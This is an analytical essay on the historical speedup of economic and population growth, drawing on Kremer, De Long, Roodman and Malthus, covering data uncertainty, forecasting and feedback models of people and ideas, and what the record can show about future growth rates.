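# The historical speedup of economic growth as evidence about how fast feedback loops can run

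## Doubling times and the long record of world output

The historical speedup of economic growth is the long-run fall in the time that the world's population and economy take to double. By the usual estimates, the human population took more than 200,000 years to double a million years ago, somewhat over a thousand years at the height of the Roman Empire, and 34 years in the 1960s. The doubling time of world output fell in much the same way but further, and is now about twenty years. Economists care about the speedup because many theories of growth, built to explain the steady expansion of rich countries in the last century or two, don't easily account for it. Some writers on the future also cite it as evidence that growth could one day be much faster than it is now.

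### Rates, doublings and loops

A growth rate is the proportional increase of a quantity per year. An economy that produces 100 units one year and 103 the next has a growth rate of 3%. A quantity growing continuously at a constant rate g multiplies by e^(gT) over T years, so it doubles when gT equals the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. The doubling time is therefore about 0.69 divided by the growth rate, which gives 23 years at 3%, 69 years at 1%, and 6,900 years at 0.01%. Growth rates for most of the record are so small that they are hard to grasp intuitively, so researchers often use doubling times instead.

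Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. It equals population times average output per person, and the only way to estimate it for the distant past is to multiply the two. For 10,000 BCE, the economist David Roodman (2020) uses a GWP of $1.6 billion in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, which corresponds to four million people each living on the equivalent of $400 a year.

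A feedback loop here is a circular process in which output turns into the things that produce more output, such as people, ideas and equipment. If a workshop has 100 machine tools that make only more machine tools, and every ten tools can make one new tool a year, it will have 110 tools after one year and 121 after two. The number of tools will keep doubling about every seven years for as long as that ratio holds. Growth with a constant doubling time is called exponential. It can be slow, even though "exponential" just means fast in everyday speech. A population that grows by 0.01% a year forever is growing exponentially.

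Now suppose a second workshop gets better as it gets larger, so its first doubling takes eight years, its second four and its third two. Growth is superexponential when its doubling time shrinks as the quantity gets larger. The second workshop starts out slower, but after 14 years it has 800 tools and the first has about 380. If the pattern continued exactly, there would be infinitely many doublings within 16 years (8 + 4 + 2 + 1 and so on), so it has to break down before then.

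### Where the ancient numbers come from

No census of the world exists for any date before modern times, so the long population series are reconstructions. The Stone Age figures come from Edward Deevey, who in 1960 multiplied an assumed population density by an assumed inhabited area. For 300,000 BCE he assumed 0.012 people per square kilometre over 85 million square kilometres, which gives about one million people. For 10,000 BCE onwards the main source is the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Compilers of such series draw on ancient censuses and on studies of how many people a given kind of farming can feed. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer combined both sources with United Nations figures for the twentieth century to make a single table running from one million BCE to 1990.

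Where the published population series overlap, they rarely differ by more than 30%, although around 5000 BCE one series has a population about eight times that of the others. Roodman points out that the compilers copied and adjusted one another's figures, which makes the agreement weaker evidence of accuracy than independent estimates would provide. De Long (1998) had already warned in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C* that agreement among the estimates does not show that they are correct.

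Output is harder to estimate. Nearly all estimates of world output before the mid-twentieth century rest on the work of Angus Maddison, who expressed them in "1990 international dollars", a unit meant to buy the same amount in every country and year. The version of his series available in 1998 began in 1820, and De Long used a regression to extend it back to one million BCE. Between 1820 and roughly the Second World War, world population grew faster when people were richer, with an extra percentage point of population growth accompanying an extra $1,165 of annual output per person. De Long assumed that the same relation held before 1820 and used it to calculate incomes from the population growth rates in Kremer's table. This follows Malthusian reasoning, in which extra output leads to more people, so income per person stays near subsistence, and a population can grow quickly only if its income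 is somewhat above subsistence.

De Long published three versions of the result. The preferred one adds a further fourfold rise in output per person since 1800 to account for new kinds of goods, because about three-quarters of present spending goes on things that did not exist in 1800. De Long admits that the multiplier is somewhat arbitrary. The second version, labeled "ex-Nordhaus", leaves out this adjustment, which was inspired by an argument from the economist William Nordhaus. The third keeps the adjustment but holds income constant before 1500. From 1800 to 2000, world output grows 59-fold without the adjustment and 234-fold with it, for average doubling times of about 34 and 25 years. The output figures below use the version without the adjustment, which shows less acceleration.

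Roodman distrusts the regression because it takes a relation from the period when the world was escaping Malthusian limits and applies it to the period when those limits held. It also matches Maddison's later estimates poorly. Those show output per person falling from $467 in 1 CE to $453 in 1000, while De Long's method has it rising from $404 to $494. Roodman's own series assumes output per person of $400 a year up to 10,000 BCE, uses Maddison's values for 1 CE, for 1000 and from 1500 on, and fills the gaps before 1500 by letting income move with population. Roodman acknowledges that this makes income per person fall slightly across the Black Death, although historians think that survivors in Europe got richer.

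### The record

The first table covers only population. It is based on Kremer's population figures and growth rates, with each rate converted into a doubling time. Each rate is the average from the date shown to the next date in Kremer's full table, which has more rows than this one.

| From | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BCE | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 233,000 |
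| 300,000 BCE | 1 | 0.0004% | 158,000 |
| 25,000 BCE | 3.34 | 0.003% | 22,400 |
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.0045% | 15,400 |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 0.034% | 2,060 |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 0.14% | 500 |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.056% | 1,240 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 370 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 280 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 120 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 83 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 34 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 38 |

In the top row, the population grows from 125,000 to one million, which is three doublings in 700,000 years. Nobody knows the starting figure to within a factor of several, but the finding that growth was slow doesn't depend much on it. Even if there had been just two people in one million BCE, reaching four million by 10,000 BCE would have taken only 21 doublings, or one every 47,000 years on average.

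Doubling times also fell very unevenly. Population doubled in the 500 years after 1000 BCE, a pace it did not reach again until about 1000 CE. In Kremer's table, population did not grow between 200 and 400 CE, in the century of the Mongol invasions, or between 1600 and 1650, when the Thirty Years' War devastated central Europe and the Ming dynasty collapsed in China. It fell from 360 to 350 million in the century of the Black Death. Anyone looking back a few generations from one of these periods would have seen no acceleration.

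The second table shows output, which combines population and income per person. It starts with GWP in 1 CE in De Long's series and lists, in round numbers, the date of each doubling since.

| Doubling of GWP | Ends around | Length (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1000 | 1,000 |
| 2nd | 1570 | 600 |
| 3rd | 1765 | 200 |
| 4th | 1860 | 100 |
| 5th | 1900 | 40 |
| 6th | 1940 | 40 |
| 7th | 1960 | 20 |
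| 8th | 1975 | 15 |
| 9th | 1995 | 20 |

Roodman's series is similar for the first six doublings, which took roughly 1,090, 470, 230, 90, 33 and 32 years. This is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on De Long's regression, but it isn't an independent check on the population figures, because both series use mostly the same ones before 1500.

The two tables measure different things, and the gap between them grows over time. The growth rate of output is the growth rate of population plus the growth rate of output per person. For most of history, growth in output per person was close to zero, so output and population doubled at a similar pace. In the 1960s, population grew by 2% a year and output per person by 3%, so total output grew by 5% a year, a doubling time of about 14 years. Growth was fastest in that decade in both tables, and the acceleration has not resumed since.

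The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027 (Kurtenbach 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). The world economy doubles in about 20 years at 3.5% and about 22 years at 3.1%, which is consistent with the most recent doubling in Roodman's data, from 2000 to 2019. The forecast for advanced economies is much lower, at 2.1% for 2026, a rate that would double their output in 33 years.

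### How wrong the figures could be

The most widely used error ranges for world population come from HYDE, a database of past population and land use. *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (Klein Goldewijk et al., 2017) puts the uncertainty at plus or minus 95% for 10,000 BCE (Roodman gives it as 100%), 75% for 1 CE, 25% for 1700, 5% for 1900 and 1% for 2000. Its central estimate is 232 million people for 1 CE, with a range of 58 to 406 million, and 592 million for 1700, with a range of 444 to 740 million. Klein Goldewijk et al. based these ranges partly on the spread of published estimates and partly on their own judgement, and attached no probability to them. They also give ranges twice as wide, and think the truth is very unlikely to lie outside them.

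These ranges cover population and land use. GWP estimates also contain error from the income figures, and neither De Long's series nor Roodman's uses direct income estimates for years before 1 CE.

Some rows of the population table are much less reliable than others. The doubling time of 15,400 years after 10,000 BCE depends on an estimate of only five million people in 5000 BCE. Klein Goldewijk et al. put the number at 19 million, with a range from 2 to 36 million, and on their central estimates population doubled about every 2,400 years over the same five millennia. That would place much of the speedup several thousand years earlier than Kremer's table does. Whether such uncertain figures can support a fitted curve is disputed, but all of these estimates show that world population once took thousands of years to double and later took a few decades.

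In De Long's series the fastest growth rate is about 17,000 times the slowest. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, a short analysis of the same data, gives the range as five orders of magnitude, which is somewhat too high. The argument from history treats this range as an existence proof, meaning that large speedups are possible because they have happened. Someone in 10,000 BCE who took the growth of the previous hundred thousand years as the natural limit would have been wrong by a factor of hundreds or more. Likewise, today's doubling time of about twenty years need not be the shortest that feedback between an economy and its technology can reach.

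## What an existence proof from history can and cannot show

Strictly speaking, the growth record is an existence proof only for speeds that economies have already reached. For the world as a whole, the fastest is the 14-year doubling time of the 1960s. Some large national economies have grown by about 10% a year while catching up with richer countries, which is a doubling time of seven years. Anyone who thinks the whole world could grow faster than that needs a longer argument. The usual one has four steps:

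1. Past growth came from feedback, with output turning into more people, ideas and equipment.
2. The doubling time of this process fell by a factor of about ten thousand.
3. At each stage, people had little in their experience to suggest the pace that came later.
4. So the fact that a pace is familiar is only weak evidence that growth can't go faster.

Faster growth might still be impossible, but the pace of the last century is not a good enough reason to believe that. Writers on growth also draw stronger conclusions from the same history, but those conclusions require more assumptions.

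| Conclusion | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The timescale of growth is not fixed | A large fall in doubling times |
| Expectations based on the recent past can be wrong by orders of magnitude | The fall, and evidence that recent experience gave little warning of it |
| There is a base rate for further acceleration | The fall, a way to count accelerations, and a reason to think that their causes can still operate |
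| The trend predicts a particular future pace | All of the above, and a formula that fits the past and goes on holding |

The weakest conclusion doesn't depend on whether feedback caused doubling times to fall. It would hold even if the cause had been a long run of good weather. The cause matters when using the fall to predict future growth because, unlike good weather, a feedback loop can keep shortening its own doubling time. Errors in the ancient figures also matter more for the conclusions further down the table, since they could invalidate a fitted formula without casting doubt on the fall itself.

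Open Philanthropy gives a simple version of the second conclusion in a 2021 report on whether growth could exceed 30% a year. In 1750, growth had never been above 0.3% a year, so an economist who trusted the observed range would have ruled out 3%. That economist would have taken 230 years as the shortest possible doubling time, when 23 was possible. The economist is hypothetical, so the example doesn't show what people at the time expected.

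### What people expected at the time

Roodman writes that hardly anyone foresaw the agricultural or industrial revolutions. Nobody can check this for agriculture, since the first farmers had no writing. There is some evidence about the industrial revolution, but it is more mixed than his claim suggests.

Some people in the late eighteenth century did expect acceleration. The best evidence is probably *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), by the English economist Thomas Robert Malthus. He opens by reporting that scientific discoveries, the spread of printing and the French Revolution had persuaded "many able men" that enormous changes were close. He describes the great question of the day as whether humanity would now move "with accelerated velocity" towards unlimited improvement. Adam Smith had already written in 1776 that England's wealth had been growing since the time of Henry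 VIII, and that the pace seemed to have sped up. But Smith did not predict a future growth rate, and the optimists Malthus was answering, William Godwin and the Marquis de Condorcet, were largely interested in a better society and longer lives.

Malthus allowed that Britain might double its food production in 25 years with the best possible policy, but he thought it impossible that production could quadruple in 50. At most, he granted, every 25 years might add as much food as the island produced in 1798, which would multiply production fivefold in a century. He considered even this "certainly far beyond the truth". Under this schedule, growth would average 2.8% a year in the first 25 years, 1.6% in the second and 0.9% in the fourth. Malthus's most generous case therefore had the doubling time of food production lengthening when the world's doubling time was about to shorten.

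He was less wrong about food than this might suggest. He applied the same schedule to the whole earth, and it allows food production to grow roughly eightfold between 1800 and 1980. World population rose about fivefold over that period, so food production stayed within his limit unless food per person also rose by more than half. The schedule fails badly as a guide to total output. It allows a ninefold rise over two centuries, but world output grew 59-fold between 1800 and 2000 in De Long's more conservative series. Most of that growth was in things other than food, and much of it made people richer instead of more numerous.

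Malthus also knew of a case of very fast growth. The population of the United States had been doubling every 25 years, and he used this as his standard for how fast population grows when food is plentiful. World output now has a doubling time close to that. People in 1798 could therefore see something like the later pace in one small, land-rich part of the world, but Malthus didn't believe production could keep up with such population growth for long.

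The classical economists before and after him mostly expected growth to end in a "stationary state", in which capital and population stop increasing. Smith thought that a country could eventually acquire all the riches that its soil, climate and situation allowed. David Ricardo argued that a growing population would push farming onto worse land and squeeze profits until investment stopped. In *The Principles of Political Economy*, published in 1848, Mill wrote that economists had always more or less seen that growth would end this way. He thought the richest countries would reach the stationary state very soon if technology stopped improving and capital stopped flowing abroad to less developed regions. In De Long's series, world output was then near the end of a doubling that took about a century, and the next doubling took 40 years.

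This is decent evidence that able people in the middle of the speedup did not expect what followed, but weaker evidence that they would have called a twenty-year doubling time impossible. Mill's forecast depended on a condition that was never met, because technology kept improving. The stationary state is also a limit on an economy's size, which an economy could approach quickly or slowly. The premise about observers seems right if it means that nobody had good grounds to expect anything like the later pace for the world as a whole, but wrong if it means that there were no hints.

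In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) presents a forecast in which the economy's doubling time falls to a few weeks. He admits that this sounds fantastic, but replies that similar predictions before earlier transitions "would have seemed similarly fantastic". That is probably true, and it fairly answers someone who rejects the forecast only because it is strange. But it gives no reason to believe the forecast, since many false predictions would have seemed fantastic too.

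### A forecaster in 1000 CE

Suppose a forecaster in 1000 CE has the rows of Kremer's population table up to that year. The world's population has grown from 170 million to 265 million over the past thousand years. If the forecaster expects it to grow by the same proportion over the next thousand, they will predict about 410 million people in 2000 CE. The actual population had passed four billion by 1980.

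A more careful forecaster might treat the fastest growth on record, a doubling time of 500 years after 1000 BCE, as the limit. That allows at most a fourfold increase between 1000 and 2000 CE, which is still far too low. By the 1960s, population was doubling about fifteen times faster than this limit. By Open Philanthropy's figures, world output grew only 1.7-fold between 200 BCE and 1000 CE, more slowly than in the thousand years before, so the forecaster could reasonably have thought that the speedup was over.

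The base rate a forecaster could have drawn from this history depends on whether they counted in years or in doublings. The table contains one very large acceleration, around the start of farming. One in about 300,000 years suggests a 0.3% chance of another in the next thousand years. The population had doubled eight times since 300,000 BCE, so counting in doublings gives a chance of about one in eight for each further doubling. The industrial acceleration arrived within the next three doublings, so counting in doublings did much better. But the forecaster would have needed some view about causes to choose that method, and without one the base rate could be almost anything. Feedback provides a reason to count in doublings, because in a feedback loop the size of the system matters more than the date. Hanson suggests, for example, that the chances to discover a faster way of growing might increase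 in proportion to the size of the economy.

Extrapolating the trend goes worse still. Suppose the forecaster uses the formula

growth rate = s × (population)^B,

where s is a constant and B, the scale effect, measures how strongly growth responds to size. Between 5000 BCE and 1000 BCE the population grew tenfold and the doubling time fell from 2,060 to 500 years. That gives B = ln(2,060/500) / ln(10), or about 0.61, and a doubling time of about 180 years at a population of 265 million. Under this formula, the time left until population becomes infinite is the current doubling time divided by 0.69B, which here is about 420 years. So the forecast is an infinite population around 1420.

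Suppose the forecaster replaces the row for 1000 BCE with the row for 1 CE, when there were 170 million people and the doubling time was 1,240 years. B falls to about 0.14, and changing that one row moves the date of infinite population by more than 11,000 years, to around the year 12,700. A proper statistical fit would use every row and be less erratic, but whoever ran it would still have to decide how much of the slow millennium was noise. Both versions correctly predict that growth would speed up again, but they are no use for predicting when.

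The forecaster could have safely concluded that doubling times had varied by a factor of hundreds, so the current one was unlikely to be fixed by a law of nature. That would have been worth knowing, even though it was not enough to predict when the growth rate would change or what it would become.

### Inside and outside views

Roodman approaches the modern version of this problem with a distinction from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A forecaster taking the inside view works from the specifics of the case, while one taking the outside view ignores most of them and looks at how similar cases turned out. Someone planning a new kitchen could add up the days needed for plumbing, wiring and tiling (the inside view) or ask the neighbours how long their kitchens took (the outside view). Kahneman and Tversky found that adding the outside view makes forecasts more accurate, and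 people who manage large projects or forecast political events have since adopted the idea.

Roodman describes the inside view of world growth roughly as follows. Even the United Nations' high projection has population growth slowing from 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. Income per person in the United States has grown by a steady 1.7% a year since 1820. Poorer countries grow faster while they catch up, then slow down, as Japan did. So world growth should settle at 2.5% a year or less, a doubling time of 28 years or more. Each step is sensible, but none uses evidence from before 1820.

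Roodman's outside view treats the whole record since 10,000 BCE as the set of similar cases and estimates how growth rates have tended to change as output rose. The resulting curve, taken literally, has output becoming infinite this century, which is impossible. Roodman thinks forecasters often learn most from where the outside and inside views disagree, and he doesn't propose to replace the inside view with the outside one. He concludes that the inside view understates how unstable growth could be.

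It is a strange outside view, though, because there is only one world economy. Roodman's cases are not separate, as the neighbours' kitchens are, but successive stretches of a single history, each starting where the previous one ended. There is also more than one reasonable set of cases to choose. Someone who used the past two centuries of steady growth in American income per person as the base rate would expect no acceleration.

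Open Philanthropy puts some weight on both the recent data and the long record, with more on the recent data for near-term forecasts and more on the long record for distant ones. Without a theory of why growth sped up, it neither expects another large increase nor rules one out, a position its report calls the "ignorance story". Without such a theory, the historical record seems to support wide uncertainty about future growth, but not any particular probability of a much faster pace.

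### Objections

Malthus knew an early form of the argument. He wrote that the best case for unlimited human progress rested on how far people had already come and on the difficulty of saying where they would stop. He rejected it in his ninth chapter because a limit can exist even if nobody can locate it. Breeders of Leicestershire sheep wanted small heads and legs, and they had a maxim that careful breeding could achieve any degree of refinement. If that were true, the head and legs would eventually vanish. Malthus couldn't say where the process would stop, but he was sure that the sheep would never have a head as small as a rat's. Similarly, no gardener could claim to have seen the largest possible carnation, yet no carnation would ever grow to the size of a cabbage.

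This is correct, and it refutes the inference from "growth sped up" to "growth can speed up without end". It does little against the weaker claim that today's pace is poor evidence of a limit. Malthus rejected the giant carnation because he knew the stalk was too weak to hold one up, not because carnations had always been small. A comparable argument about growth would have to identify what limits it, such as the time it takes to raise a child or build a factory, and show that this limit can't be avoided.

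Another worry is that future loops may not resemble past ones. For most of history extra output led to extra people, but that link has since broken in rich countries. If a new loop runs through something else, we might learn very little about it from the old loop's record. One reply is that the past was not uniform either. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth* considers the possibility that history was a few distinct growth modes, each with its own dynamics, instead of one continuous acceleration. Karnofsky is arguing against the view that forecasts of transformative AI face a very high burden of proof because they would break a pattern of constant growth. He thinks either reading of history answers this, since growth has broken from its earlier pace on both, though he accepts that his case would be somewhat weaker with separate modes. That seems right,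 but it only shifts the burden of proof, and anyone arguing that a specific new loop would be fast still has to study that loop.

The sample is also tiny. If economic history is read as a series of growth modes, it contains two transitions to a faster economy, or three counting the earlier shift from the slow growth of animal brains to the spread of humans. Hanson has to assume that the next transition will resemble these few, and his estimate of the next doubling time ranges from about a week to four years, depending on which model and which past transition he uses. In one abstract of the paper, he writes that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

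Using data only up to 1900, one of Hanson's models projects a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold rise. (His preferred model gives 22-fold.) But the industrial speedup was already in the data by 1900, so this tests forecasting within a transition, which is probably much easier than forecasting the next one. Roodman came closer to the harder test in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), where he fitted his curve only to data through 1700. Actual output in 1820 was higher than about 95% of his simulated paths. The small sample is therefore a strong reason to doubt precise predictions, but a much weaker reason to doubt that expectations can be badly wrong, because a couple of large surprises are enough to show that large surprises happen.

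Finally, the historical evidence is subject to a selection effect. Economists who compile long histories of output probably exist only in societies where growth has already taken off, so nobody in a world that stayed at the forager pace would be writing about the absence of a speedup. Roodman's simulations give a sense of how much this could matter. He ran his growth formula forward twenty times from 10,000 BCE, with random shocks. Growth exploded by 3000 BCE in one run but still hadn't by 5000 CE in others, and people in those slow runs would have had a very different record to study.

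Selection can't undermine the possibility of a speedup, since a single case is enough to show that. But it weakens any estimate of how likely speedups are, because anyone able to make the estimate was almost certain to find some in their past. Looking at places where growth was slow partly corrects for this. Kremer compared five regions that were isolated from one another for thousands of years, and their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. The chance of a perfect match at random is one in 120. This is some evidence that larger populations did advance faster, and that the pattern doesn't appear only when viewed from the most advanced region. But we can't use five regions on one planet to estimate how often growth speeds up across a whole world.

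## How a loop of people and ideas shortens its own doubling time

Kremer compared isolated regions to test a model of why growth sped up. The model is a loop in which better technology lets the same land support more people, and more people come up with more new technology. With just the first link, the Malthusian one, population grows only as fast as technology happens to improve. Adding the second link makes growth accelerate, even if nobody becomes more inventive.

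### Kremer's model step by step

Output (Y) depends on technology (A), the number of people (p) and land. Land is fixed, so it can be left out of the formula:

Y = A × p^α,

where α is between 0 and 1. Because everyone shares the same land, each extra person adds less output than the one before. The quantity 1 − α is land's share of output, and Kremer takes one-third as a generous estimate of it, which makes α two-thirds. If population then doubles with no change in technology, output rises by only 59% and output per person falls by 21%.

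The next step is Malthusian. Population grows when income per person is above some level m and shrinks when income is below it. This level need not mean near-starvation, since it is just the income at which births match deaths. Kremer assumes that the adjustment is instant, so income is always m and population is whatever number technology can support at that income:

p = (A/m)^(1/(1 − α)).

If α is two-thirds, population is proportional to the cube of technology, so a 10% improvement in technology supports 33% more people at the same low income per person.

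The third step is about invention. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something regardless of how many other people there are, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. If each invention improves technology by a given percentage, then

growth rate of technology = g × p,

where g is research productivity per person.

Putting these together gives the result. Since population varies with the cube of technology, it grows three times as fast as technology does, or 1/(1 − α) times as fast in general:

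growth rate of population = g/(1 − α) × p.

So the growth rate of population is proportional to population, which is hyperbolic growth, with a scale effect of B = 1.

Suppose that 100 million people improve technology by 0.05% a year. Population then grows by 0.15% a year, a doubling time of about 460 years. With 200 million people, technology improves by 0.1% a year and the doubling time is 230 years. With 400 million, it is 115 years. Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, express the same result in absolute numbers. When population rises from 10 million to 100 million, the number of people added each year rises a hundredfold, because the growth rate is ten times as high and applies to ten times as many people.

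Assuming that population adjusts instantly to technology is a reasonable approximation only while technology changes slowly. People can multiply only so fast, so if technology keeps speeding up, population eventually falls behind and income rises. In Kremer's fuller model, the higher income finally brings birth rates down.

### Why ideas do the work

Exponential growth doesn't require people to affect one another. If two valleys each have 1,000 people and grow by 1% a year, their combined population also grows by 1% a year, even if they have no contact. Roodman traces this observation to a 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues. For the combined population to grow at a faster rate than each valley would alone, people in one valley have to speed up growth in the other.

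Ideas can do this because they are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use them at once without using them up. Every farmer can copy the design of a plough, even though each plough can work only one field at a time, and designing it takes the same work however many farmers copy it. If the two valleys begin to share ideas, each benefits from twice as many inventors, so technology in both improves twice as fast with no change in population. If an invention were useful only to the household that made it, a larger population would produce more inventions but need proportionally more of them, and the growth rate would stay the same.

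People also crowd one another, since they share a fixed amount of land. The economist Charles Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, built a related model in which crowding offsets some of the gains from new ideas. With his parameter values, population growth of 1% a year eventually gives technological growth of 1.5% a year, while crowding subtracts only a third of a percentage point from income growth. If crowding outweighed the gains from nonrival ideas, technology and population would still grow without end, but living standards would never take off.

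A Tasmanian could not have copied a Roman, so it may seem odd to treat the ancient world as one population. Korotayev and Malkov reply that most people lived in a connected zone, which began in West Asia around the start of farming. By the end of the first millennium BCE, this zone stretched from the Atlantic to the Pacific, and societies along it shared wheat, ploughs, wheeled transport and ironworking. Ironworking had spread across it within a few centuries. Kremer's model also allows ideas to spread slowly, as long as they eventually spread. This defence seems fair for the early part of the record but weaker for the later part, because a delay of 300 years hardly matters when population takes 2,000 years to double but matters a lot when it takes 200.

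Kremer's model doesn't imply that populous countries should be richer or more inventive than small ones. Belgium, his example, is rich because it can use technology from everywhere, not because it invented much of it. He also considers whether extra people make everyone poorer and poor people invent less. Doubling the population cuts income by 21% in the short run. This would cancel out the doubling in the number of inventors only if each person's inventiveness fell by half, which requires inventiveness to vary with the cube of income. Over longer periods the problem mostly disappears, because population in the model grows in response to better technology and income stays where it was.

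### How much shorter each doubling gets

The forecaster in 1000 CE used a more general form of Kremer's result:

growth rate = s × y^B,

where y is the size of the population or economy. Solving this equation gives the time that y takes to double:

doubling time = (1 − 2^(−B)) / (s × B × y^B).

When y doubles, y^B is multiplied by 2^B and the rest of the formula stays the same, so each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. If B = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last. As B approaches zero, the ratio approaches one and growth becomes exponential. If B is negative, each doubling takes longer than the last.

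If one doubling takes T years, all the later ones together take

T × (2^(−B) + 2^(−2B) + 2^(−3B) + ...) = T / (2^B − 1).

This total is finite for any B above zero. The table uses T = 19, the length of the latest doubling in Roodman's data.

| Scale effect (B) | Length relative to previous doubling | Next three doublings (years) | All later doublings together (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 17.7, 16.5, 15.4 | 265 |
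| 0.55 | 0.68 | 13.0, 8.9, 6.1 | 41 |
| 2/3 | 0.63 | 12.0, 7.5, 4.8 | 32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 9.5, 4.8, 2.4 | 19 |

Roodman's preferred estimate of B, based on output since 10,000 BCE, is 0.55, and B is 1 in Kremer's simple model. The formula has to fail before the time in the last column, so that column is not a forecast. The formula has arguably failed already. If the doubling from 2000 to 2019 had followed it, growth would have sped up to 5.3% a year by 2019 with B = 1, or 4.4% with B = 0.55. The IMF's figure for 2025 is 3.5%.

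The table does show how little a loop needs in order to accelerate. Growth is exponential only if B is exactly zero, and Roodman argues that economists usually get exponential growth by assuming it. In standard models, some input, such as technology or the workforce, grows at a constant rate set outside the model. In Roodman's model, output produces every input (technology, equipment, people and their skills), and growth at a constant positive rate essentially never happens with plausible parameter values.

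Growth isn't guaranteed in Roodman's version either, because technology and equipment decay and people die. In one simulation, population starts at 1 and the other three inputs at 0.03117, and growth explodes around 1800 after a very long quiet period. Roodman picked the starting value to get that date. In another, the three inputs start at 0.03107 and the economy declines into a poverty trap. The same feedback can therefore amplify a decline as well as a rise, and a 0.3% difference in the starting inputs can determine which happens.

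### When ideas get harder to find

Kremer's third step assumes that inventing a 1% improvement is as easy with advanced technology as with primitive technology. Jones had questioned this assumption, and Kremer adopts his more general version:

yearly increase in technology = g × p × A^φ.

The original model has φ = 1. A lower φ means each further percentage improvement is harder to find. Kremer's extreme example is φ = 0, where every invention adds the same absolute amount to technology, so each one adds a smaller percentage to what already exists.

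Growth still accelerates in this case. Population varies with the cube of technology, so when technology has doubled, population has risen eightfold. There are then eight times as many inventors, each producing half as large a percentage improvement, so technology grows four times as fast. Since four is eight to the power of two-thirds, the growth rate of population is proportional to population to the power of two-thirds, instead of to population itself. Each doubling therefore takes 63% as long as the last, which is the corresponding row in the table above.

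More generally, in this model

B = 1 − (1 − φ) × land's share of output.

If part of output comes from capital, which people can accumulate, land's share may be closer to a tenth than a third. With a share of a tenth, B is 0.9 even if φ = 0. Growth stops accelerating only when φ falls to −2 if land's share is a third, or to −9 if it is a tenth. Roodman's four-input model also has a threshold of −9.

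Modern evidence falls between these thresholds. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research in the United States became much less productive between 1930 and 2015. Roodman reports that their estimate corresponds to a φ of about −2.1 if the input to research is people, and about −3 if it is money. A φ of −2.1 would be just enough to stop Kremer's loop from accelerating if land's share is a third, but B would still be about 0.7 if the share is a tenth. So declining research productivity doesn't by itself refute the model, and how much fixed resources hold back production matters at least as much. It is also doubtful that an estimate from modern American research applies to the Bronze Age.

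The rate of invention could also rise more or less than proportionally with the number of inventors. People sometimes invent the same thing twice, and Jones allows for this by assuming that twice as many researchers produce only 68% more ideas. But larger populations also allow more specialisation and more contact between inventors, which could raise output per inventor. Kremer tried to settle this by fitting the general equation to his population table. His estimates of B range from about 0.9 to 1.4, depending on how he weights the periods and whether he stops the data before population growth slowed. If these are right, duplication can't have mattered much. Kremer himself advises treating the estimates with caution, and Roodman objects that the method treats each random shock as an isolated error instead of letting it affect later growth.

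If a compiler underestimates population at some date, growth after that date looks too fast, so a small population appears to grow quickly. Kremer's model predicts the opposite, so random errors of this kind would tend to hide the pattern rather than create it.

### Regions separated by rising seas

A fit to world population can't show that people drive technology, because the two rose together and the model assumes that technology drives population. The isolated regions are more useful because their land areas had nothing to do with technology. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges and almost ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island nearby. If the regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors, so they should have advanced faster and ended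 up more densely populated.

Kremer compares the regions in about 1500, just after Columbus. The last column shows what his simple model predicts when he sets research productivity to match the Old World.

| Region | Land (million km²) | Population (millions) | People per km² | Predicted people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
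| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | – |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and the elaborate calendars of the Aztecs and Maya. Australians were hunters and gatherers. Tasmanians lacked several tools found on the Australian mainland, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles, and by Kremer's account they had no way of making fire. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. The one-in-120 chance of a random match is for five regions, including Flinders Island. For the four that were still inhabited, the chance is one in 24.

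The simple model ranks the regions correctly but gets the numbers badly wrong. Its predicted density for the Americas is too low by a factor of six, though Kremer raises it to about 0.2 by assuming a larger starting population and treating sub-Saharan Africa as separate. Matching the Old World's density also requires research productivity about six times as high as his main regression on world population suggests. With that higher productivity, the Old World would have been growing by about 1.4% a year in 1500, but his table has world population growing by 0.25%.

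With four or five cases, we also can't separate the effect of the number of inventors from the effects of other things that come with a large landmass. The Old World had more wild plants and animals worth domesticating, and the geographer Jared Diamond argues that such differences explain why farming began earlier in some places. An early start in farming would produce much the same ranking.

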